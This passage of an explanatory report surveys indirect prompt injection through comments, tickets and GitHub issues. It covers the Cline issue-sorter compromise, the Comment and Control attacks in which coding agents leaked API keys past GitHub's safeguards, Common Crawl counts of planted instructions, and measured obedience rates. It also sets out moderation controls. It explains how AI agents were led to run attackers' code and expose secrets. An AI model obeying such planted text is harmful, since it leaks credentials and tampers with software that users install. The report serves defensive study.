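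Some of Brave's other suggestions do not depend on the model distinguishing the user's instructions from the page's content. The browser could ask the user before the agent sends an email, or keep the agent out of logged-in accounts when the user only wants a summary. Summarising a Reddit thread requires no access to Gmail, so the user would lose nothing. This restriction would help less with tasks like booking a flight, where the agent may need to both read web pages and use an account.

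Browser agents were still vulnerable a year later. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

### No confirmed theft through a ticket or contact form

As of early December 2026, no public report documents a confirmed case of criminals stealing data by planting instructions in a company's support tickets or contact forms. The only similar channel with documented thefts is bug reports on code-hosting sites, which attackers used in 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents with planted instructions.

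The lack of confirmed cases is only partly reassuring, because such a theft would be hard to recognise. In the Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations, nobody broke a password or exceeded an account's permissions. In the logs, the theft would look like an authorised user's assistant doing its normal work of reading records and updating a ticket. AppOmni suggests comparing the task a user gave an agent with the tools the agent then used. An agent asked to categorise one ticket should not copy the contents of another, but a company can notice this only if it keeps detailed records of its agents' actions.

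The attacks may also be harder in practice than in a demonstration. An outsider usually does not know whether a company uses an AI agent to read its tickets, what that agent can reach, or what an employee will ask it. The researchers knew or controlled all of this. Waizel and colleagues, Chaikin and Sahib, and AppOmni each describe an attack that worked, but none gives a success rate. Most of the companies behind these findings also sell protection against such attacks or, in Brave's case, a rival product, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. In several cases, however, the affected vendors confirmed the behaviour and changed their products or advice in response.

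## 2026: Bug reports and comments on GitHub lead to real theft

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, anyone with an account can open an *issue*, usually a bug report or a request for a new feature, and comment on existing ones. They can also open a *pull request*, which proposes a change to the code. Public projects depend on these contributions, so they cannot simply block strangers from making them.

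Planted text can take effect much faster on GitHub than it did in Noma's attack on Salesforce, where a malicious lead had no effect until an employee asked the agent about it. GitHub projects run much of their routine work through *workflows*, files that specify what GitHub's automation system, GitHub Actions, should do after an event such as a new issue or comment. A stranger's post can start a workflow within a second, according to Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware, quoted by Owen (2026) in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*.

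A workflow that publishes new versions of a program needs permission to act for the project, often in the form of a *token*, a secret code that works like a password. A thief with the token can send altered software to everyone who installs or updates the program, which security researchers call a supply chain attack.

Attackers can also study a public project in advance, because it keeps its workflow files alongside its code. Anyone can read in those files which model handles new issues, which tools it has and whose posts it accepts. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a company's support desk uses an AI agent at all.

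### An AI issue sorter at Cline

Cline is a coding assistant developed publicly on GitHub, and the company has reported 5 million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read and responded to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this workflow by opening an issue. Claude could run shell commands, which are instructions to a computer's operating system, on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job.

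The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, so a title could contain instructions as well as a bug description. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing this on his own copy of the project. Claude ran his code in every attempt, with no chance to inspect it first, but Khan does not say how many attempts he made.

Khan spent more than a month trying to get the company to respond.

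| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline added the issue sorter |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | He tried three more times to reach the company and got only a ticket number |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release workflow failed in ways that suggested tampering |
| February 9 | Khan published the flaw; within 30 minutes Cline removed the sorter and began replacing its credentials |
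| February 10 | An anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working Cline credentials, and he warned the company |
| February 11 | Cline told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody used a Cline token to publish an unauthorised version |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline published a clean version |

The unauthorised release was a version of Cline's command-line program, which programmers download from npm, a public registry of software packages. It matched the previous release except for a new version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer.

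The release was live for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. A report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's normal downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. The thief therefore probably attracted no extra downloads and reached people who were already installing or updating Cline that morning. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected may have been smaller than the number of downloads.

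Cline says that OpenClaw posed no security risk and that nobody accessed users' data. In *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, Gooding agrees that OpenClaw is not malicious in itself but considers it a risk because it has broad access to the computer and connects to messaging services.

The thief could have published something far worse. Khan was most concerned about Cline's extensions for code editors, which run with all the user's permissions and can often access passwords and source code. Cline had replaced the tokens for those extensions on February 9.

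### From sorting issues to publishing software

The issue sorter's GitHub permissions were modest. It could read the project's code but not change it, and it could write only to issues. It also had no publishing token. But it shared a *cache*, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. In outline, an attacker could get from one to the other as follows:

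1. A planted issue title gets Claude to run the attacker's code in the sorting job.
2. That code puts altered files in the shared cache.
3. The nightly release job loads those files and runs them as part of its normal work.
4. The release job has the publishing tokens, so the altered files can read them and send them to the attacker.

Only the first step involves a language model. In Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, an older kind of injection gave an outsider control of a workflow that had no secrets and a read-only token. That workflow also looked harmless, but Khan recognized the danger of what it could leave in the cache. Programmers who check an agent's permissions one job at a time can miss this kind of connection between jobs.

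Cline's main releases went through a workflow that required a maintainer's approval, but a thief with the nightly token could bypass it and publish a main version directly. On npm, a token of this kind is tied to a particular package, and Cline published its nightly and main versions under the same package name.

### What is known about the theft

Cline's post-mortem confirms that the sorter was vulnerable and exposed an npm token, and that a third party used the token on February 17. It explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through an issue, but does not say that the third party did so.

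Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache. The failed nightly jobs showed an unusual pattern that his own public demonstration tool can leave. He considered the issue sorter the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. In his timeline, he wrote that the person behind the February 17 release "presumably" exploited the same flaw. Neither Khan nor Cline identified the issue that carried the instructions.

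Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw, but Gooding's title calls the cache attack "suspected", and in the AI Incident Database, the actor "reportedly" used prompt injection. The more cautious wording fits the published evidence better, because the theft and misuse of the token are certain, while the issue sorter is only the most likely explanation of how the thief got it.

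Ordinary mistakes also contributed. Khan's first report went unanswered for 39 days while the sorter stayed online. When Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline also found nothing unauthorised in its past releases, but somebody could still have copied a token and not yet used it. Deleting the right token on February 9 would have prevented the release on February 17, even if the thief already had a copy.

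### Three coding agents and a public comment box

Cline had given its agent unusually broad tools, but other coding agents were vulnerable too. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

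| Product | Its job | Where the researchers put the text | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Check proposed code for security flaws | The title of a pull request | An API key, in the workflow's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Help with a project's issues | An issue's title and comments | The project's Gemini API key, in a public post |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Take on an issue and write the code for it | An issue | Credentials that three additional safeguards were meant to protect |

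An API key identifies a customer to a paid online service, so anyone who copies it may be able to use the service at the customer's expense. In the Gemini test, the agent posted the key on the issue page, so the attacker did not need a server to receive it. A coding agent has all three parts of Willison's trifecta when it holds a secret, reads strangers' posts and can reply in public.

GitHub's agent was the best protected of the three. According to ThreatCluster, which reposted Guan's account, GitHub had added three safeguards that operate while the agent runs: a filter on the settings available to it, a scan for secrets, and a firewall that limited its network connections. Guan got past all of them. The safeguards probably still stop cruder attacks, but the result suggests that it is risky to give an agent a valuable credential and rely on them to keep it from leaking.

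All three companies paid bounties for the reported security flaws, with Google paying $1,337. According to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, none of them published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the standard label for a known software flaw. Many organisations rely on these notices to learn which of their programs need attention. Cline did publish an advisory about its unauthorised release, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists the affected version.

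CVE numbers arguably suit prompt injection poorly, because they work best when a company can name a version that fixes the problem, and no version of an agent is guaranteed never to obey planted text. But an advisory can also describe dangerous settings, and a project that had exposed its agent to strangers could have used that information in April.

In July, Noma, the company that discovered ForcedLeak, demonstrated an attack called GitLost on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature for running AI agents inside GitHub Actions.

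A more serious finding followed in August. The Hacker News' *Claude Code and Gemini CLI Flaws Let a GitHub Issue Reach CI* (2026) reported that an attacker could run code on the machines that handle automated jobs for Anthropic's and Google's own coding-agent projects by opening an issue from an account with no special rights. An attacker who can run code can look for anything the job can reach, not just the one key that an agent happens to print. Many programmers also install the software that these projects produce. Anthropic and Google had the same kind of exposure as their customers, so inexperience at a small company does not fully explain what happened at Cline.

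### Posts that attack scripts instead of models

An attacker can also use an issue to steal credentials without fooling a model. Many workflows run short programs called shell scripts, which may use text from the post that triggered them, such as an issue's title. GitHub can insert the title into the script before the computer runs it. If the title contains code, the computer may run that too. This is called *script injection*, and it works much like SQL injection.

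In October 2026, Radware reported a campaign that used this flaw. Owen, drawing on a report in The Register, describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments on 61 public projects, including some run by Google, Brave and GitHub. The attacker posted these 83 within 45 minutes on September 1. They came from 74 accounts, many with genuine histories, which suggests that the attacker had hijacked those accounts. Radware suspects that one person was responsible.

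Each post hid its code in an HTML comment, so a maintainer reading the issue in a browser would not see it. The code tried to collect the workflow's stored settings, which often include tokens, and send them to the attacker's server. Radware found evidence that the code ran in two cases, but could not establish whether the attacker gained the right to change either project or tampered with any software. The code may also have run in other cases.

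| | Radware's campaign | The Cline case |
|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| What read it | Shell scripts | Claude |
| What had to go wrong | A script treated the text as part of its own code | Claude treated the text as instructions |
| How to repair the flaw | Pass the text to the script separately, as data | No complete repair while the agent reads strangers' text; restrict its tools or remove it |
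| What followed | Code ran in at least two cases, with no confirmed tampering | Somebody used a stolen token to publish software, probably after getting in this way |

Script injection is easier to find and fix. The mistake has a recognisable form, and *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* (rulestack, 2026) gives a 30-line check for it. Once a programmer passes the title to the script as data, rewording the attack does not help the attacker. This fix does not work for a model that sorts issues, because the model has to read the title to do its job. A project could therefore fix every script and still bring back much of the same danger by adding an agent. Cline's post-mortem calls shell access for such a model "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

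Older methods still work well for attackers. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes a late February campaign by an account called hackerbot-claw, which presented itself as an autonomous research agent running on a Claude model. The account ran code in several projects and stole credentials that allowed changes to a project. Orca Security lists one prompt injection attempt in the campaign, against a workflow that used Claude, and says it was detected and blocked.

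Conventional attacks in the same campaign succeeded. According to StepSecurity, any GitHub user could comment on the Akri project to start a workflow that ran a script from that user's own pull request. The attacker's version of the script ran before the job failed at a later step that needed valid credentials. One blocked prompt injection is too little evidence to conclude that such attacks usually fail, but they were unnecessary where projects were vulnerable to easier methods.

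Some of the largest thefts on GitHub need no planted post. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that a program spread through stolen tokens, ran in more than 1,800 code repositories, and took workflow secrets and cloud credentials. Even a single token matters because a thief can use it to get into further projects, whichever kind of injection exposed it.

### Narrower permissions and automated checks

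Cline removed its AI issue sorter and said that any similar automation in the future would be read-only, with no shell access. Khan had suggested keeping the sorter but limiting it to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed. Either change would have prevented the attack he demonstrated, even if Claude still followed planted instructions.

The company also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, so other jobs can no longer pass altered files to those workflows through it. For npm, Cline replaced its long-lived token with temporary permission that GitHub Actions obtains for each release, so a stolen credential cannot be used weeks later. Each version now carries a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it.

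These measures work best together. Temporary permission alone would not stop an attacker already running code inside the release job, because that code could publish during the same run, and the signed record would name Cline's genuine workflow. Removing the cache closes the known way into that job. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name with their own credentials, so that an attacker who broke into the nightly job could reach only the people who had chosen to test unfinished software.

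Projects can also limit who can start an agent. Cline had chosen a setting that let people without write access trigger Claude, and Akri's workflow did not check who had commented. In an advisory about the February campaign, Openwall (2026) recommended adding such checks, granting minimal permissions, and keeping users' text out of shell commands.

Restricting who can start the agent suits an agent that writes code, which a project can reserve for its own developers. It works less well for an agent that sorts issues, because most bug reports come from outsiders. A maintainer could approve each issue before the agent reads it, but that takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The maintainer would also have to check the raw text, since the rendered page does not display HTML comments. A trusted developer can still ask an agent to work on an issue that a stranger wrote, so checking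 who starts the agent does not establish who wrote the text it reads.

GitHub has begun to look for these mistakes automatically. Version 2.26.0 of CodeQL, its tool for examining code without running it, added detection of prompt injection. AInauten, a site that summarises AI news, advises small teams to try the tool on examples they know to be unsafe before using it to decide whether software is ready for release.

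In October 2026, GitHub added a scan for AI applications and agents. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* lists indirect prompt injection among the risks it detects. A companion scan looks for conventional flaws, including the unsafe insertion of text into shell commands. Developers have to enable the two scans separately.

Such a scan examines the software a project is building, not the posts strangers send it. It can warn a programmer that outside text reaches a model with powerful tools, ideally before anyone exploits the connection. If the text goes into a shell script, the programmer can usually fix the code without changing the feature, but if it goes to an agent, the programmer has to decide which tools and credentials the agent can do without.

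## 2025 and 2026: What surveys of the web found

The Cline case suggests how much damage one planted post can do to a badly configured project, but not how common the danger is. That depends on how many systems read strangers' text, how often people plant instructions in it, and how often models follow them. Researchers have measured each of these, but never all three on the same systems.

### Shop chatbots that read customer reviews

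Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin that connects it to a commercial model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found traces of the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Most of the sites were small, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports. The study left out larger help-desk products such as Zendesk.

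These figures overstate the number of working chatbots. When the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

Plugins usually collect information about a business by copying the text of its web pages. Fifteen of the 17 plugins did this without separating the site's own text from customers' reviews and comments. They then passed the text to the model under one of the usual role labels, which range in authority from "system" (the most) to "tool" (the least).

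| Role the plugin gave to the copied text | Whose words the role is for | Number of plugins |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | 7 |
| Assistant | The model itself | 4 |
| User | The person chatting | 3 |
| Tool | Outside sources | 1 |

In seven plugins, a stranger's review therefore reached the model with the same authority as the developer's instructions. The researchers could not see the labels in most of the commercial plugins, so they inferred them by questioning the chatbots. In their tests, this method had given the right answer whenever the model complied with the request.

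To see whether this happened in real shops, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots that ran on the most popular plugin, one of the seven. Of these shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them. The researchers asked the chatbots in those 36 shops about particular reviews, for example why a certain customer had complained about a product, and 13 answered with details from the review.

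Kaya and colleagues planted nothing on these sites, so the 13 cases show an open route for poisoning but don't demonstrate an attack. With a sample of 100, the true share among shops using this plugin could plausibly range from 8% to 21%. They think their count is too low, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

Most of these chatbots could only reply with text. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them, on about 2% of the sites with that plugin. Some searched the web or booked appointments, and 42 had tools written by the site's own developers. The descriptions of those tools suggested they could look up orders, read databases or help recover passwords. The researchers did not test them because doing so might have triggered a real action.

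Thirteen of the 15 plugins did not show shop owners which text the chatbot had retrieved, so an owner would struggle to trace a strange answer to its source. Eight plugins also had a separate flaw that let visitors forge the earlier part of a conversation without planting a review.

### The same comment under different labels

To measure how much the label matters, Kaya and colleagues built a private copy of a water-bottle company's shop from 35 of its product pages. On one page, they added a comment with instructions to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. An ordinary customer's question about the product then brought the comment into the model's context. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running each combination of settings ten times.

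When the software labelled the retrieved text as tool output, the attack succeeded in 6% to 13% of runs on average, depending on the other settings. When the software appended the text to the developer's instructions, the attack succeeded in 28% to 41%. The rates differed widely between models, as these results from the least protected setting show.

| Model | Successes in 10 runs, text appended to the developer's instructions | Successes in 10 runs, text labelled as tool output |
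|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |

Several smaller models never followed the appended text. The researchers think more advanced models are better at following whatever is in the developer's instructions, including a sentence a customer wrote.

Ye and colleagues found that models recognise a speaker mainly by how the text sounds, which suggests that labels should have a smaller effect. However, the two studies used different models, and Kaya and colleagues changed the text's position as well as its label. They also measured what the models did, while Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. Labelling text correctly seems worthwhile, but some attacks succeeded even with correct labels and stricter developer instructions.

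Kaya and colleagues reported the risk from planted comments to the makers of two popular plugins, but neither had acted by the time the paper appeared. The researchers also built a tool that finds customers' text on a page so that a shop can separate it from the shop's own text.

### Planted instructions on 1.2 billion pages

An attack on an exposed chatbot requires someone to plant text for it to read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million websites, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They got 27,860 matches. After checking these, partly in groups of similar cases, they confirmed 12,075 as prompt injections. The rest were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

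| Who added the instructions | Instructions | Share | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| People who posted job adverts, product listings and similar material | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users who commented or posted on forums, blogs or social media | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Instructions planted by users were rare. The 127 pages containing them amount to about one in 9.4 million. A broader definition of user-generated content would include job adverts and marketplace listings, which also come from a site's customers. That would raise the total to 2,185 pages, still only about one in 550,000.

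Site operators can plant text in ways that commenters usually cannot. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers do not display.

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. When the researchers looked up the affected pages in the Internet Archive, 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained planted instructions. But when they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a job advert had expired.

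To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instructions from two services that scan internet-connected machines. An instruction could have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions, out of 15,387 |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from copying or reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
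| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or a system's hidden instructions | 13 |

Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. Only 13 instructions, on ten websites, were meant to extract information. The researchers did not break down the aims by author, so the table does not show what the 220 instructions from users were for.

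### What a web crawl misses

Searching for known phrases works best for finding crude attempts. It can miss instructions that are in other languages, disguised, newly worded, or inside images, so Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

The survey also cannot find false claims, because it searches only for phrases used in planted instructions. Those phrases would not match the fake safety warnings that Zendel and colleagues wrote about diving centres or the tip about an invented restaurant in Austin. Nobody has published a comparable count of false posts meant for AI systems.

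Common Crawl contains little from social media or pages that require a login. It contains nothing from support tickets, contact forms or private messages, because these never appear on the public web. The attacks on Jira, Supabase and Salesforce all used such private channels, where an attacker has a better chance of reaching an agent with access to customer records. Only the companies that hold the tickets could count the planted tickets, and none has published a figure.

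Page counts also give an abandoned blog the same weight as a popular forum thread. One comment planted on a page that search engines rank first may reach more models than hundreds that no system retrieves.

### Instructions on attackers' own websites

Security companies have also published examples of planted instructions, but these examples rarely involve users' posts. In April 2026, Google reported on a series of Common Crawl scans that covered blogs, forums and comment sections but little social media. Most of the instructions were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. The few that aimed to steal data were simple, and one was plainly the website author's own experiment.

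Google found 32% more malicious instructions in the February 2026 collection than in the November 2025 one. It published no underlying counts, so the rise may involve only a few pages. It also did not count users' posts separately. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that researchers at the security company Forcepoint published real-world examples the same week.

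Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases in 2026. In all of them, the instructions appear to come from the people who ran the websites. One site advertised military-style glasses at a fake discount and contained hidden instructions telling AI advertisement checkers to approve it. Unit 42 judged the positive customer comments on the page to be fake. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working advertisement checker.

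Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more operations. In one, a site disguised as software documentation contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence. The same people ran ten projects on GitHub, a platform open to anyone, and used them to link agents to similar sites under their control. A site selling running shoes appears in both this report and Unit 42's, so the two reports partly cover the same operation.

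Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but these were larger than the site requested, so they are not evidence that any agent was tricked into paying.

The other operation imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they were also given the genuine one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it was given the fake and other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given only the fake. Similarly, an assistant may be more likely to reject a false number in a comment if the coffee shop's official contact details are always in its context.

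### How often models obeyed what was already online

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found worked. They randomly chose 100 different instructions, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

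| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's complete response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable, at 8% on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two commercial models of undisclosed size, including GPT-5.4, obeyed in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

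Most of the instructions were hidden from human readers, and the researchers think the page's structure helped models detect that. With the code stripped out, a hidden instruction looks like an ordinary sentence. The two lowest-ranked formats in the table are weak evidence for this explanation, because models often failed on long pages before they could follow any instruction. The browser outline is better evidence, because it caused few failures and still cut the rate from 3.9% to 1.1%.

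Page structure may help a model less with a customer's comment, because comments are usually visible and their placement gives less reason for suspicion. The page's code may still show that the text belongs to the comment section. However, the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined mostly removed the code and kept the visible text, so the plain-text rates are more relevant for those chatbots.

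In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates are well below those in the water-bottle experiment, probably because the attacks differed. Kaya and colleagues wrote several versions of their instructions and kept the most effective, while much of the planted text on the web came from people playing pranks or protesting. The summary test also gave the models no tools, so it measured how often a planted sentence changed a summary, not how often an agent would leak data.

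### Newer models and repeated attempts

Tests that use attacks designed to succeed give higher rates, even for advanced models. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed success rates on LivePI, a test of indirect prompt injection, from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also listed 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 27.8% for GLM-5.

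The number of attempts matters as much as the model. Anthropic published unusually detailed results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card, a developer's report on its own tests. VentureBeat reported these figures from it in February 2026:

| Where the model was working | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
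| A computer's graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| A computer's graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| A computer's graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

No single number describes how well the model resists planted text. A buyer who saw only the coding result would think it immune, while the single-attempt result alone understates the risk from a persistent attacker. The same model also scored 10.7% on LivePI.

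The success rate grew from 17.8% to 78.6% more slowly than it would have if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. In that case, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The test evidently included some situations where attacks succeeded within a few attempts and others where all 200 failed.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depended on how the attack reached the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that the model rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Comments, reviews and tickets reach a model as outside content.

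Models seem to be improving. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. On Anthropic's wider tests of attacks against agents, though, it performed about as well as its recent predecessors.

Companies replace their models every few months, so these rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic had already moved to Claude Mythos 5.2 by November 2026, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card. Companies' own tests are also hard to compare, because each company chooses its own attacks and tasks. A low score is most informative when the attackers knew the defence and adapted to it.

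### A low rate over many readings

A success rate of about 1% is more worrying for a website whose chatbot reads the same comments all day than for somebody asking a single question.

Suppose a comment in the coffee shop's help centre contains a planted instruction, and the assistant retrieves it in 1,000 conversations. If the model follows it 1.1% of the time, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.011 = 11. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.011)^1,000, which is more than 99.9%. The table repeats the calculation with other rates from the summary test.

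| Success rate per reading | Chance of at least one success in 10 readings | In 100 readings | In 1,000 readings | Expected successes in 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% | 2 |
| 1.1% | 10% | 67% | More than 99.9% | 11 |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | More than 99.9% | 39 |

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the assistant can do. Eleven successes would embarrass the shop if they produced nonsensical answers, but would cost it money if they produced unauthorised refunds. An attacker may need only one success against an agent that holds a publishing token.

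The calculation assumes that each reading succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same comment repeatedly. In the water-bottle experiment, many combinations of model and setting succeeded in either none or all of ten runs. A rate of 1.1% across many different instructions could therefore mean that about one in 90 works nearly every time and the others never do. The average over many comments would still be 11 successes per 1,000 readings, but those successes would come from a few comments that affect almost every customer who asks. An attacker would then gain more by rewording a failed comment than by waiting for more people to trigger it.

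## 2023 to 2026: Moderating and screening text before a model reads it

If a single comment can mislead almost every customer who asks about a subject, the best time to stop it is before the assistant can retrieve it. The coffee shop can do this when an account submits the comment, during any moderator review, after the comment appears on the page, or before it enters the index that the assistant searches.

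| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account age and reputation | Instructions or false claims from throwaway accounts | Hijacked accounts and patient attackers |
| Rate limits | Floods of posts, votes or ratings | One effective post |
| Holding new users' posts for human review | Visible instructions, and claims the reviewer can check | Plausible claims, and text the reviewer's screen does not show |
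| Removing invisible text | Hidden instructions | Visible instructions and false claims |
| Automated detection | Instructions that resemble known attacks | Reworded instructions and most false claims |
| Delay before indexing | Anything that somebody notices and deletes in time | Text that nobody questions |

Communities developed most of these controls to stop spam and abuse, so moderators usually ask whether a post would bother readers. But readers may not be able to see a planted instruction, and a false claim may look helpful to them. A forum moderator would have had no obvious reason to remove the tip about the invented restaurant in Austin. A "report" button has the same weakness, because readers report only what they can see and object to.

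### Who is posting, and how often

Account rules make an attacker prepare in advance. German Wikipedia, for example, gives editors trusted status automatically only after at least 300 edits. But an account with a good record can still post harmful text. Many of the accounts in the September 2026 GitHub campaign had genuine histories.

Rate limits help most against attacks that require many submissions, such as most feedback poisoning. They help less against planted reviews, because a few fake reviews on a long page were enough to mislead the models.

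Review sites have dealt with fakes for much longer than AI developers have. Zendel and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Yelp by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that reviewers' behaviour was a much better guide than their wording to which reviews Yelp had filtered out. The study measured agreement with Yelp's own filter, so it can't show how many fakes the filter missed. Later systems look for groups of accounts that review the same businesses within a short period. A fake can copy the style of an honest review, but it is harder to give many accounts separate and believable histories.

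Comparing the accounts behind comments can expose a false claim even if the moderator doesn't know the truth. If five comments give the same repair number, and all five accounts appeared in the same week and never bought a machine, the shop has good reason to investigate. A single comment from an ordinary account leaves no such pattern, and a small shop has few records to compare.

### What happened when Wikipedia reviewed edits first

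The best evidence on holding posts for review comes from Wikipedia's FlaggedRevs software, which holds edits from people without accounts and from new accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 language editions for a year before and a year after each introduced the software.

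The number of bad edits that readers could see fell sharply. Before the change, about 67% of new registered users whose first edits never appeared came back to edit again, and the system reduced that rate by only 2%. People without accounts contributed somewhat less. Contributors showed little sign of sending in better edits because they expected a review.

An edit counted as bad if somebody later reversed it, so a hoax that fooled the reviewers would have counted as good. The result is therefore stronger evidence about vandalism than about plausible false claims.

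Waiting times depended on the number of volunteers. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers and a median wait of two hours for an edit by someone without an account. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days.

FlaggedRevs still lost support. To find out why, Tran, Take and colleagues analysed 67 documents, mostly discussions among Wikipedians, and interviewed seven people for *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (2024). Some editors disliked dividing users into trusted and untrusted, and feared that reviewers would favour their own views. Others thought newcomers would lose interest if their work did not appear at once. English Wikipedia concluded that it had too few volunteers to review every article, and used a reduced version mainly on heavily vandalised ones. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped adding the system to new sites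 in 2017.

Reviewers also disagreed about what they were supposed to check. German Wikipedia's guidance was to look for obvious vandalism, and one editor asked whether that included deliberately false information. Anyone moderating text that a model will read would face the same question. A reviewer looking only for obvious vandalism would approve a comment with a wrong repair number. The shop's staff could check the number in seconds, but a volunteer on a travel forum can't easily inspect a diving centre's equipment.

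### Text that the reviewer cannot see

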